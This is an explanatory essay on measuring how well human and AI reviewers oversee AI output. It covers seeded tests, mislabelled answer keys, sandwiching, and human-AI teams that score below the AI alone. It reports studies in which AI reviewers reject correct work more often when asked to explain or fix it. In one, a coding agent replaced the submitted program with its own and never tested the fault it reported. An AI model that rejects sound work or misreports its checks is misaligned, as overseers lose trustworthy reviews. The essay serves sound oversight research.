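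The experts may do worse on natural errors, because the researchers kept only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video. One researcher also set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments, which could have biased them towards the AI. But when the researchers used the experts' original, unaided scores as the reference, the experts separated planted errors from correct scores just as well.

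### Where the known answers come from

Reviewers' own judgments can't always serve as the answer key for testing them. An *EduPanel* video on cell division placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. The AI identified the mistake, but all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they watched the video unaided, so a vote among them would have labelled it correct.

An office can sometimes wait to find out whether the AI's work was right. If the AI estimated last year's costs for each shop, the final accounts will show which estimates were wrong. The office can also pay a specialist to check a small sample thoroughly, which costs far less than having the specialist review everything. Or it can take a spreadsheet that a specialist has verified and break one formula, so that even someone who couldn't have built the spreadsheet knows exactly what is wrong with it.

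Sometimes no single specialist knows the right answer, but several can rule out wrong ones. A heart specialist may be unable to diagnose a patient but certain that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates an AI's accuracy from such judgments. Suppose each question has four options and the specialists rule out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer from the AI will match the excluded option a third of the time, so the AI's error rate is three times the rate of matches. In a test of reviewers, this method can supply answers known to be wrong but none known to be correct, so it can measure a catch rate but not a false-rejection rate.

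Sandwiching, which uses an AI whose ability falls between that of non-experts and experts, was an early answer to the same problem. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed finding ways to help the non-experts reproduce the experts' judgments. In the full design, non-experts work with the AI, and experts only judge the result at the end. If a method works on many such tasks, people may have some reason to trust it where there are no experts to ask.

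The first experiment, by Bowman and colleagues, used existing answer keys in place of experts. On specialised exam questions, people were right 57% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 66% at best. On questions about a long story, the figures were 49%, 77% and 67%. But the participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the AI worked. Most reviewers get no such feedback. The participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question was as confident as the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time.

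Better answers don't prove that people could spot the AI's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the AI on an exam question were less likely to get it right. They suspect that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the AI. Someone who does that can beat both the AI and their own unaided score without catching any errors in work they could not have done themselves. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any method of oversight with accepting whatever the AI produces. More recently, Zhou and colleagues returned to using expert judges. In their setup, a non-expert steers an AI that is writing a software requirements document, and an expert who took no part in the writing judges how well it matches what the user wanted.

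GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, once suited this kind of research well. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that on the 198 hardest questions, experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. An AI that scores between those two figures fits the sandwiching design, but Artificial Analysis now lists a top score of 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page says the company no longer runs the test on new models. A model that good gets only about seven of the 198 questions wrong, too few to measure how often reviewers catch errors. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggests moving to tasks that involve images, take longer or are harder to grade, or dropping the requirement that human experts beat the AI. Sandwiching, however, depends on having experts who outperform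 the AI. In 2021 Cotra guessed, though she said she was very unsure, that methods that had worked with experts available would keep working without them.

### When the known answers are wrong

A seeded test is only as good as its labels. If a piece marked wrong is really correct, the test penalises a reviewer who rightly accepts it, and the measured catch rate falls. If a piece marked correct is really wrong, the test counts a good catch as a false rejection. Suppose a share m of the pieces marked wrong are really correct, and a share n of those marked correct are really wrong. If reviewers treat mislabelled pieces like any others of their true kind, then:

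measured gap between the two rates = (1 − m − n) × true gap

Mislabelling in either direction therefore makes a good reviewer look worse, sometimes much worse. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examined AI-written database queries that an automatic check had rejected. Database experts judged the rejected answers from two of the models and agreed that only about 37% were wrong. If an office used those answers as its wrong pieces, a perfect reviewer would appear to catch 37% of errors, and the manager, whose true catch rate is 50%, would appear to catch 31%. Some of the mislabelling came from errors in the queries that were supposed to be correct. One of them combined two tables without matching their rows and returned fifteen names instead of five.

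When some reference answers are wrong, a larger share of an AI's apparent errors are really correct answers as the AI improves. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong. When an AI is 60% accurate, about 7% of its apparent errors are really correct answers. When it is 98% accurate, about 71% are. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. Physicists audited questions from three public sets that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. They blamed the question, the reference answer or the grading in 148 of 152 cases, and the model in the other four. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same value.

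How an office looks for bad labels also affects the result. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit of every question that at least one of several strong AI models got wrong. The audit removed 5.3% of all questions. An audit like this can find correct answers marked wrong, but it will miss wrong answers marked correct if every model made the same mistake. An office that rechecks a label only when its manager complains has a similar problem, because the manager won't complain about labels that match their own mistakes. It is better to recheck a random sample of both kinds of piece, ideally with a specialist who can't see the label or the manager's decision. Any piece that specialists can't agree on should be left out.

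## How review changes as models overtake their reviewers

A test of a reviewer measures only how well they review work from the AI used in the test. Offices often replace their AI, and the next one may produce better analyses than anyone on the staff could. The finished work should then improve too, provided reviewers leave good drafts alone.

### Thirteen models and one level of quality

Merali's trial from December 2025 suggests that this can't be taken for granted. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short tasks from their own professions, either alone or with one of 13 AI models that Merali assigned at random. Screening rejected about 90% of applicants, and nearly half of those accepted had at least five years' experience. Tasks took 26 minutes on average and paid $15, or $30 if an expert in the field graded the result at least 5 out of 7.

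Merali's comparison with models working alone covers only tasks that required just analysis and writing, such as judging suppliers' contracts or interpreting a statistical test. It excludes tasks that required outside tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. On the analytical tasks, models working alone gained 0.51 points with each tenfold increase in training compute (the computing power used to train them), and the best averaged above 6.0, against 3.52 for unaided people. But people who used a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they used.

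| | Model alone | People using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | about 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | about 5.0 to 6.0 | about 4.3 |

People with a weak model did better than either the model alone or people without AI. People with one of the strongest models also did better than people without AI, but much worse than the model alone. They scored 4.35, compared with 6.0 for the model and 3.52 for people without AI, so they fell short of the model by two-thirds of its lead over unaided people.

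The flat line is less certain than it looks because it is based on 167 pieces of work. The estimated change was −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to 0.27. That rules out people having passed on all of the models' 0.51-point improvement, but they could have passed on half of it. The grades for models working alone come from 109 pieces by 11 models, about ten per model, so the averages for individual models are also rough.

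When Merali analysed grades by the models' release dates, grades on the analytical tasks rose by nearly 0.4 points for each year of progress. This apparently opposite result mixes the benefit of having any AI with the benefit of having a newer one, because the calculation treats people who had no AI as if they had a model from November 2022. The same problem affects Merali's estimate that each year of progress cut the time per task by 8%. Among people who all had an AI, work was about 6% faster for each tenfold increase in the model's compute, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

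### Did people make good work worse?

The trial doesn't establish Merali's claim that participants with the strongest models actively degraded the models' work. For the claim to be true, those participants must have had an excellent draft and made it worse.

The participants typed their own requests into a plain text chatbot and assembled a submission from the replies, rather than judging a finished draft. Someone who pasted in the whole task probably got something close to what the model produced alone, but if someone asked only for an outline, the model never wrote the draft that would have earned a 6. On average, participants rated their use of the chatbot at 3.59 out of 5, which suggests that many did a good part of the work themselves.

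The pay may have mattered too. The bonus began at grade 5, so a participant gained nothing by raising a 5 to a 7 and could earn more per hour by stopping early. But pay can't be the whole explanation, because the average grade ended up below 5. A participant with one of the strongest models could have submitted its work unchanged within minutes and probably collected the bonus. Either most participants never got such a draft, or they didn't realise how good it was.

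Some participants may well have submitted the model's work unchanged. Suppose half of them did, and the other half's grades did not depend on the model at all. Grades would then have risen by about 0.26 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is near the top of the confidence interval. So the results are consistent with about half the participants submitting the model's work unchanged, but not many more.

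An office can answer this question for its own staff more easily than Merali could for the participants. It can save each AI draft next to the version the manager sends out, and have a specialist grade a sample of both without knowing which is which. If the drafts score higher than the edited versions, the editing is making the work worse. If the drafts are poor even though the AI does well when given the full task, the problem is what the staff ask for, and telling them to edit less won't help.

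### Why translators did benefit from better models

An earlier trial by Merali, from 2024, had a different result. Three hundred professional translators put English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, either alone or with one of 13 models. For each tenfold increase in a model's compute, the translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.25 points out of 7, or 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the grades vary).

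Translators may have been better placed than consultants to recognise a good draft and leave it alone, because they can compare each sentence with the original and are experts in the language of the result. A consultant reading an AI's market analysis has nothing comparable to check it against. The translators also had to reach a grade of 6 for a bonus, which gave them a reason to keep improving work that would have satisfied the consultants. The largest model in the trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, may have been less far ahead of the translators than the best models of 2025 were of the consultants. Merali didn't test any of these explanations.

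The two results may also be closer than they look. A rise of 0.25 points lies just inside the confidence interval for the consultants, analysts and managers. The translation trial had 1,800 tasks, so it could detect an effect that the later trial could easily miss. But the translation trial did not test models translating alone, so the translators' work may have improved with each model and still have been worse than the model's own.

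Merali registered a plan for the translation trial in *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (2024) before the trial started, and both papers cite that registration. Its public part covers only translators, split into one group without AI and 13 groups with different models. So no public plan committed Merali in advance to comparing consultants with models working alone. Researchers who choose comparisons after seeing the data can find striking patterns by chance, so this result needs repeating more than the word "preregistered" suggests.

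### Which partner is better

Other experiments support the general pattern, though not the flat line. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that the results depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

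In one of these experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was 4 points worse than the AI alone. People asked to identify birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was 17 points better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule an AI. If so, when an office's AI overtakes its staff, their corrections could go from improving the results to making them worse, even if nobody changes how they work.

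The experiments in that analysis mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI. It uses AI agents to search for new experiments, read the papers and extract the numbers, and had covered 420 papers by late October 2026. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.35. That shortfall was 0.23 in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so there's no clear sign that it has grown.

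Only 54 of the 451 experiments also measured the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20, and results varied so widely that the average poorly predicts what would happen in any one office. The analysis also covers only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to appear long after the models they test. The shortfall was smaller where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

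Doctors using a model can score far below the model alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Their median score was 74% with the usual resources and 76% when they also had GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

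A more structured procedure seems to close part of such a gap. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which 70 clinicians and an AI assessed cases independently, and the AI then summarized where the two agreed and disagreed. The clinicians averaged 82% when they gave their assessment first and 85% when the AI did, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the clinicians who used it could have been due to chance. The procedure closed about half to two-thirds of the 15-point gap. The two trials used different cases and AI systems, so comparing them can't show how much of the improvement came from the structure.

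### When people still add something

People can improve on an AI that is better than they are. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and a small Llama model 39%. People working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. People also did better with the Llama model than on their own, although it was less accurate than they were.

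Using a better model still made surprisingly little difference to how well people and AI did together. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o added 24 percentage points to what people could do alone and the small Llama model added 16. The models were 32 points apart on their own, and the margins of error are wide enough that the gap of about 8 points with people involved could be due to chance. Merali found much the same pattern, except that in Riedl and Weidmann's study people could improve on the stronger model, because GPT-4o got 29% of the questions wrong.

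The participants could also question the AI and ask for explanations. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice and its explanation but could not reply. People who saw the advice did better than people without it only on questions the AI got right, and they did worse on every question it got wrong. A manager who must accept or reject a finished spreadsheet is in much the same position, so studies in which people converse with an AI may overstate how well ordinary review works.

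### When people misjudge how good the AI is

The joint result can even get worse as the AI improves. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, used a mathematical model of a worker with limited time to work out when this could happen. Putting more effort into a project makes it more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, total output rises as the AI improves, because the worker can safely spend less time on each project. If the worker overrates the AI, effort can fall faster than the AI improves, and total output may drop for a while. If the worker underrates the AI, output still rises, but more slowly.

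When a reviewer overrates a better AI, more errors can get through than before. Suppose an AI gets 20% of analyses wrong and the manager reviewing them catches half of the errors, so 10% of analyses go out wrong. A better AI gets only 15% wrong, but the manager has heard how good it is, starts skimming and catches only a fifth of the errors, so 12% go out wrong.

In Qi and Wang's model, extra effort always makes a project more likely to succeed, so a worker who underrates the AI only wastes time. A real reviewer who underrates it may also reject or rewrite correct work, which can make the finished work worse. Merali's participants may have done this with the strongest models, but grades alone can't show whether they did. A test seeded with known errors and known correct pieces can help distinguish too much trust from too little. A manager who has come to trust the AI too much will catch fewer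 of the errors than before, while one who trusts it too little will reject many of the correct pieces.

### Telling a newer model's work from an older one's

A manager would have less trouble deciding how far to trust a new AI if they could see how much better its work was. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model of such comparisons in 1927. It assumes that each piece of work has a true quality, and that a judge perceives this quality with some random error. If the two pieces differ in quality by Δ and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of σ, then:

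chance of picking the better piece = Φ(Δ ÷ (σ√2))

Φ turns a position on a bell curve into a probability, the reverse of the z used to calculate d′. The √2 comes from the judge making an error about each piece, since the two errors together have a spread of σ√2. If the pieces are equally good, the chance is 50%.

A careful judge's errors might have a standard deviation of half a grade (σ = 0.5), and a noisy judge's a standard deviation of two grades (σ = 2). If one piece is a full grade better than the other (Δ = 1), Δ ÷ (σ√2) is 1.41 for the careful judge, who picks the better piece 92% of the time, and 0.35 for the noisy judge, who picks it only 64% of the time.

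One judgement therefore says little about which of two models is better, and the office needs to collect many. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula for the number, where p is the chance that a judge prefers the better model's work:

judgements needed ≈ 2.63 ÷ (p − 0.5)²

With that many, the office has a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The formula leaves out ties and somewhat overstates the number needed when the choice is easy.

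| Judge | Quality gap between the pieces | Chance of picking the better piece | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (σ = 0.5) | 1 grade | 92% | about 15 |
| Careful (σ = 0.5) | 0.25 grades | 64% | about 140 |
| Noisy (σ = 2) | 1 grade | 64% | about 140 |
| Noisy (σ = 2) | 0.25 grades | 53.5% | about 2,100 |

A full-grade difference is as hard for the noisy judge to detect as a quarter-grade difference is for the careful judge. When the gap (Δ) is small compared with the noise (σ), the number of judgements needed is about 33 × (σ ÷ Δ)², so it quadruples when the gap halves or the noise doubles. In Merali's trial, a tenfold increase in compute raised the quality of work by about half a grade when models worked alone. To detect that, the careful judge would need about 40 comparisons and the noisy judge about 500, more than most managers will ever make.

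If the office can't find a careful judge, it can average several noisy ones. Averaging the scores of 16 people whose errors are unrelated cuts the noise from σ = 2 to σ = 0.5. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the judges share. Suppose they all overrate long reports by half a grade, and the older model writes the longer reports. If the newer model's work is a quarter of a grade better, it will seem a quarter of a grade worse, and more judgements will only make the office more confident in the wrong conclusion. Non-experts may be especially prone to shared errors when training has made wrong answers more convincing.

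Thurstone's model also connects comparing with reviewing. If wrong and correct work differ in quality by Δ, and a reviewer perceives quality with noise σ, the reviewer's d′ is Δ ÷ σ. A reviewer shown one correct and one wrong piece side by side will pick the correct one with probability Φ(d′ ÷ √2). A reviewer with a d′ of 1.03 would be right 77% of the time, and one with a d′ of 0.15 would be right 54% of the time. An office can therefore estimate d′ from comparisons if they are easier to collect than decisions to accept or reject, but comparisons won't show how good work must seem before the reviewer accepts it.

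### How small the differences between models are

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the top 15 models were as little as 3 percentage points apart on tests of professional work such as tax, corporate finance and legal reasoning.

Even a perfect judge would struggle to detect such a gap. Suppose one model gets 85% of tasks right and the other 82%, and their mistakes are unrelated. On most tasks both are right or both are wrong, so a judge who looks only at correctness has no reason to prefer either. Exactly one is right on about 28% of tasks, and it is the better model in 55% of those cases. By Lee's formula, the judge would need about 890 clear preferences, from more than 3,000 pairs of answers, and a noisy judge would need more.

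Lee measured how often this problem arises in real comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 clear votes, half would have needed no more than about 26 votes to tell apart. But in six pairs (17.6%), voters preferred the winner less than 60% of the time, and a typical pair in this group would need about 500 votes. Close results were more common when people compared code, at 41% of pairs, even though they could run the code and see what it did.

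An office that finds no difference after 50 comparisons therefore hasn't shown that the models are equally good. Lee recommends starting with 30 to 100 judgements to see whether a full comparison is practical. If 28 out of 50 judgements favour the new model, the formula gives a required sample of about 730 judgements. A sample of 50 is unreliable, though, because the true preference for the new model could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%.

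Lee also recommends using a fixed set of well-chosen tasks when judgements are scarce. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from question to question on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of questions. Lee also claims that fixed questions produce clearer winners, but the support for this is weaker. In Lee's samples, the typical winner had 78.5% of the votes on MT-Bench and 82% on Chatbot Arena, although the two samples contained different pairs. An office should choose tasks that resemble its own work, because a clear difference on other tasks may not matter to it.

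### Standards that rise with the models

Reviewers may also become harder to please as AI improves. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models that had not changed during that time. Voters could pick a winner, call a tie or say both answers were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in each of 14 pairs with many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

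Voters didn't get worse at telling the models apart, but their view of what counted as acceptable changed. In 2024, the stronger model won about 66.5% of the votes that picked a winner, and this share stayed flat while "both are bad" votes kept rising. By Thurstone's formula, 66.5% corresponds to a quality gap of about 0.6 times the noise in a single judgement.

Chen and colleagues checked several other explanations. The rise remained when they allowed for the language, content and difficulty of the questions, and for changes to the website. It also appeared when they compared each visitor's votes over time. Newcomers arrived with higher standards too, as people who joined later were more likely to call both answers bad on their first vote. Facing a strong model in one comparison did not make people harsher in the next, so standards seem to rise slowly. Across the whole site, people called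 both answers bad about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%), even though the models had improved greatly.

A vote of "both are bad" is close to a reviewer's rejection, but nobody knows which of these answers were wrong, so we can't tell from the votes whether people were rejecting more correct work or noticing more real faults. Chen and colleagues point out that a higher standard and closer scrutiny would look the same in their data. In an office, closer scrutiny could help a manager tell correct work from wrong work, while a higher standard would only make the manager reject more of both. If the manager became as strict as after the embarrassing mistake, with rates of 80% and 50%, the break-even AI accuracy would fall from 79% to 71% just as the AI was getting better.

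Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by measuring it on some pairs of models and subtracting it from the results of others. For 18 frequently judged models, this cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. An office can do something similar by keeping a stock of seeded pieces from its old AI and mixing some of them into the work the manager reviews each year. If the manager rejects more of the correct ones than before, their standard has risen, because the pieces haven't changed. The stock has to be large enough that the manager doesn't recognise the pieces.

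### Whether non-experts lose sight of the difference first

There is little evidence on whether non-experts stop noticing improvements before experts do. Chatbot Arena votes don't include information about voters' expertise, and the graders in Merali's trials were all experienced professionals. Testing this would require experts and non-experts to judge the same pairs of work from several generations of models, and specialists to establish independently which piece in each pair was better.

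Thurstone's model can be used to interpret the results. Suppose that on pairs from two older models, experts pick the better piece 92% of the time and non-experts 64%. If experts still score 92% on pairs from two newer models but non-experts drop to 50%, the non-experts can no longer see a difference that still exists. If both groups drop, the newer models may be closer in quality. In that case the non-experts may be judging as well as before, and a test without experts would have made them look worse.

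## Why reviewers reject correct work

Some reviewers check work by solving the problem themselves and rejecting any answer that differs from their own, even if they can't find a mistake in it. This method is sound if they are usually right, but they reject correct work whenever they are wrong and the AI is right.

### Rejecting whatever differs

Suppose the AI reports only whether each shop covers its costs, yes or no. The manager works out an answer without looking at the AI's, is right a fraction h of the time, and rejects the AI's answer if the two differ. Suppose also that the manager's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

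If the manager is right with probability h, they reject a correct AI answer only when they are wrong, so the false-rejection rate is 1 − h. They catch an AI error only when they are right, which makes the catch rate h. A manager who is right 90% of the time catches 90% of the errors and rejects 10% of the correct answers, so their check is informative. A manager who is right 50% of the time rejects half of the wrong answers and half of the correct ones, as a coin toss would.

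The manager accepts an answer only when it matches their own, so if they replace each rejected answer with theirs, the office always ends up with the manager's answer. Accuracy after review is then the manager's own accuracy, h, however good the AI is. A manager who is right 70% of the time would turn 90% accurate work into 70% accurate work.

Once the AI is more accurate than the manager, it is right in most of their disagreements. A manager who learned to trust their own answer over the old AI's may be wrong to keep doing that with the new AI.

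Lie detection is close to this case, because people judging whether a statement is true do about as well as chance. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere with an AI that was right 69% of the time. When people could overrule or adjust its judgments, accuracy fell to chance.

Most work can be wrong in more than one way. If a question has k possible answers and the reviewer's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the reviewer accepts a wrong answer only by making the same mistake as the AI:

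catch rate = 1 − (1 − h) ÷ (k − 1)

The false-rejection rate is still 1 − h.

| Reviewer's own accuracy | False-rejection rate | Catch rate, yes or no | Catch rate, four options | Catch rate, very many possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 90% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | nearly 100% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% | 80% | nearly 100% |

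If the manager, who would get 40% of the analyses right alone, built each one from scratch and rejected every AI version with a different total, almost no errors would get through. But the manager would also reject 60% of the correct analyses. If the assistant who gets 60% right then redid the rejected ones, review would raise accuracy from 60% to about 70% with a weaker AI, but lower it from 90% to about 74% with a stronger one.

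Experiments with AI reviewers fit this pattern. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models judged one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The models tended to solve each problem themselves and compare answers. On harder problems they rejected more of the correct answers, while the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend. In 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, the reviewing model had made a mistake in its own solution, so such mistakes explain many of these rejections but perhaps not most. On hard multiple-choice reasoning problems, the models did worse than chance overall, rejecting correct answers more often than wrong ones. By the formula, this happens on four-option questions when the reviewer's own answer is right less than a quarter of the time.

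Real reviewers and AIs often find the same questions hard, so reviewers would reject less correct work than the formula predicts. The unaided scores of Shi and colleagues' committees imply that they correctly answered about 76% of the questions the AI got right, compared with 62.5% overall. If they had rejected every AI answer that differed from their own, they would have rejected about 24% of its correct answers, not the 37.5% that the formula gives. The same overlap would have made them miss more of its errors.

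Experts, like amateurs, can have low accuracy. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians working without AI chose the best treatment in 47.1% of 225 decisions about difficult cases. If a physician with that accuracy rejected every AI recommendation that differed from their own choice, they would reject about half of the correct ones.

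Few physicians always stick to their first answer. The counts in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* imply that the AI was right in 644 of 736 decisions, and that the physicians' first answers were wrong in 171 of those 644. If they had kept their first answers, they would have rejected 27% of the correct advice. They rejected about 10% after reading the AI's answer and its sources. The sources seem to have mattered a good deal. Physicians whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time if they thought none did.

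### Accounts of the work that raise suspicion

A reviewer can also reject more correct work because their threshold has moved. The clearest evidence concerns AI reviewers.

*Beyond Accuracy* tested five language models as overseers of an assistant that recommended restaurants. Each recommendation had to meet several requirements, such as a low price and good service, and each wrong recommendation failed exactly one. The overseers always saw the customer review that exposed the problem. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same and changed only the assistant's account of its work, which ranged from nothing to a long description of how it had checked every requirement.

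Overseers rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when they had no such description and 60% when they had a detailed one. They caught at least 99% of the errors either way, and their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones (d′) hardly changed. Because they already caught nearly every error, greater suspicion could do little except add false rejections. The researchers calculate that the detailed description would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about 15 times as harmful as a false rejection.

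The effect varied greatly between models. One of Alibaba's Qwen models went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, and it was about as confident in its wrong rejections as in its correct acceptances. Rejection rates barely changed for two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. Five models are too few to show why those two were steadier, especially since both come from the same developer.

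In about 60% of the false rejections, the overseers said they couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. When the researchers labelled each review with the restaurant's name, this complaint disappeared, and the Qwen model's false-rejection rate with the most elaborate account fell from 96% to 65%. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the overseer treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed it. An office could make the same mistake by telling its reviewers to reject anything they can't confirm.

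No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether a manager would react the same way. It also can't show what effect a long account has when the error is hard to find, because the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always in view.

### Asking an AI reviewer to explain and fix

The wording of a request can also affect how readily reviewers reject work. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six AI models judge whether short programs met a written requirement. The models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when also asked to explain any rejection, and 16.0% when asked for a corrected program as well. The rate rose for all six models, by between 2.6 and 8.3 percentage points. The share of faulty programs they accepted hardly changed, at 1.0% when asked only for a verdict and 0.8% when asked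 for all three.

Farrag was repeating an experiment from *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), which had found much higher rates with five mostly older models. In an extreme case, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs in one set when asked only for a verdict, and 87.9% when also asked for an explanation and a fix.

The table shows how the average false-rejection rate changes from the original experiment to the most careful version of the new one.

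| Reviewers and labels | Verdict only | Explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's six models, same labels and scoring | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's six models, after an audit of the labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's six models, after checking disputed programs against the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |

For the fullest request, the rate falls by about 55 points from top to bottom. About 40 of those points are the difference between the two groups of reviewers when both are scored the same way. The other 14 or so come mostly from correcting labels, although the audited set also added programs in a second language, Java, and Farrag changed how the verdicts were read and averaged.

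The settings and instructions changed along with the models, so we can't attribute all 40 points to weaker reviewers. But stronger models rejected less correct work when Farrag compared models from the same developer. With the fullest request, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

Wrong labels also could not explain most of the original result. Even if one in five of the programs labelled correct had been faulty, and Jin and Chen's models had rejected all of those, the models would still have rejected about half of the programs that really were correct. For Farrag's reviewers, however, correcting the labels removes most of the apparent false rejections.

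Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons their models gave for rejecting programs labelled correct. Nearly half were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would make the program fail. Another 14% relied on an unstated requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of these objections must have been sound, because the labels were unreliable, but the office has nothing to check when a reviewer names no failing input.

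Farrag also tested a coding agent that could run programs as a reviewer, and it rejected 18.2% of the correct programs. The agent ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the submitted program with its own version and ran only that, so it didn't test the fault it had reported.

Explanations and fixes can still be useful. When the models rejected a faulty program, their explanation nearly always identified the fault, and 93.1% of their fixes passed the available tests. Farrag estimates that in 100 programs, 10 of them faulty, the fuller request would produce about two extra false rejections. That may be acceptable if a programmer reads the explanation, but if the office acts only on the verdict, it gets the extra rejections without the benefit. Applying the fixes unread is also risky, because 28.9% of those proposed for programs that still counted as correct after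 all the checks failed the tests or didn't run.

### Confidence in one's own expertise

People who consider themselves experts tend to overrule an AI more readily, whether or not their expertise helps. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 novices to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort instead of talent. They worked with and without a label from GPT-4, which the researchers had arranged to be right 80% of the time. Averaging the four versions of the task in which people saw the AI's label gives these results:

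| | Tutors | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct AI labels rejected | 18% | 11% |
| Wrong AI labels rejected | 30% | 20% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |

(The paper's own overall averages differ a little because they include the tasks that people did without the AI.)

The tutors caught more of the AI's errors than the novices did, but they also rejected more of its correct labels. In every 100 cases, the tutors rejected about 14 correct labels and caught about 6 wrong ones, while the novices rejected about 9 and caught about 4. The tutors were more willing to overrule the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong (d′ was about 0.4 for both groups). Overruling the AI more readily would have helped if it had been right only half the time.

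These tutors were experts only in a limited sense, since without the AI they did no better than the novices. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22 against 39, so something other than their training could explain the difference.

Studies of physicians have found similar behaviour in people who really were better at the task. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 ear images, then diagnose them again three months later with an AI's diagnosis shown. The AI was right 95% of the time on the main diagnosis. When it contradicted their first diagnosis, professors adopted its answer 66% of the time and senior residents 84%. The professors were more accurate than the senior residents without the AI (78.7% against 65.0%) but less accurate with it (89.7% against 93.8%). Across all the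 clinicians, the final diagnosis was right in only 31.7% of the cases where they rejected a differing AI diagnosis. However, there were only three professors, so one stubborn professor could account for much of the gap.

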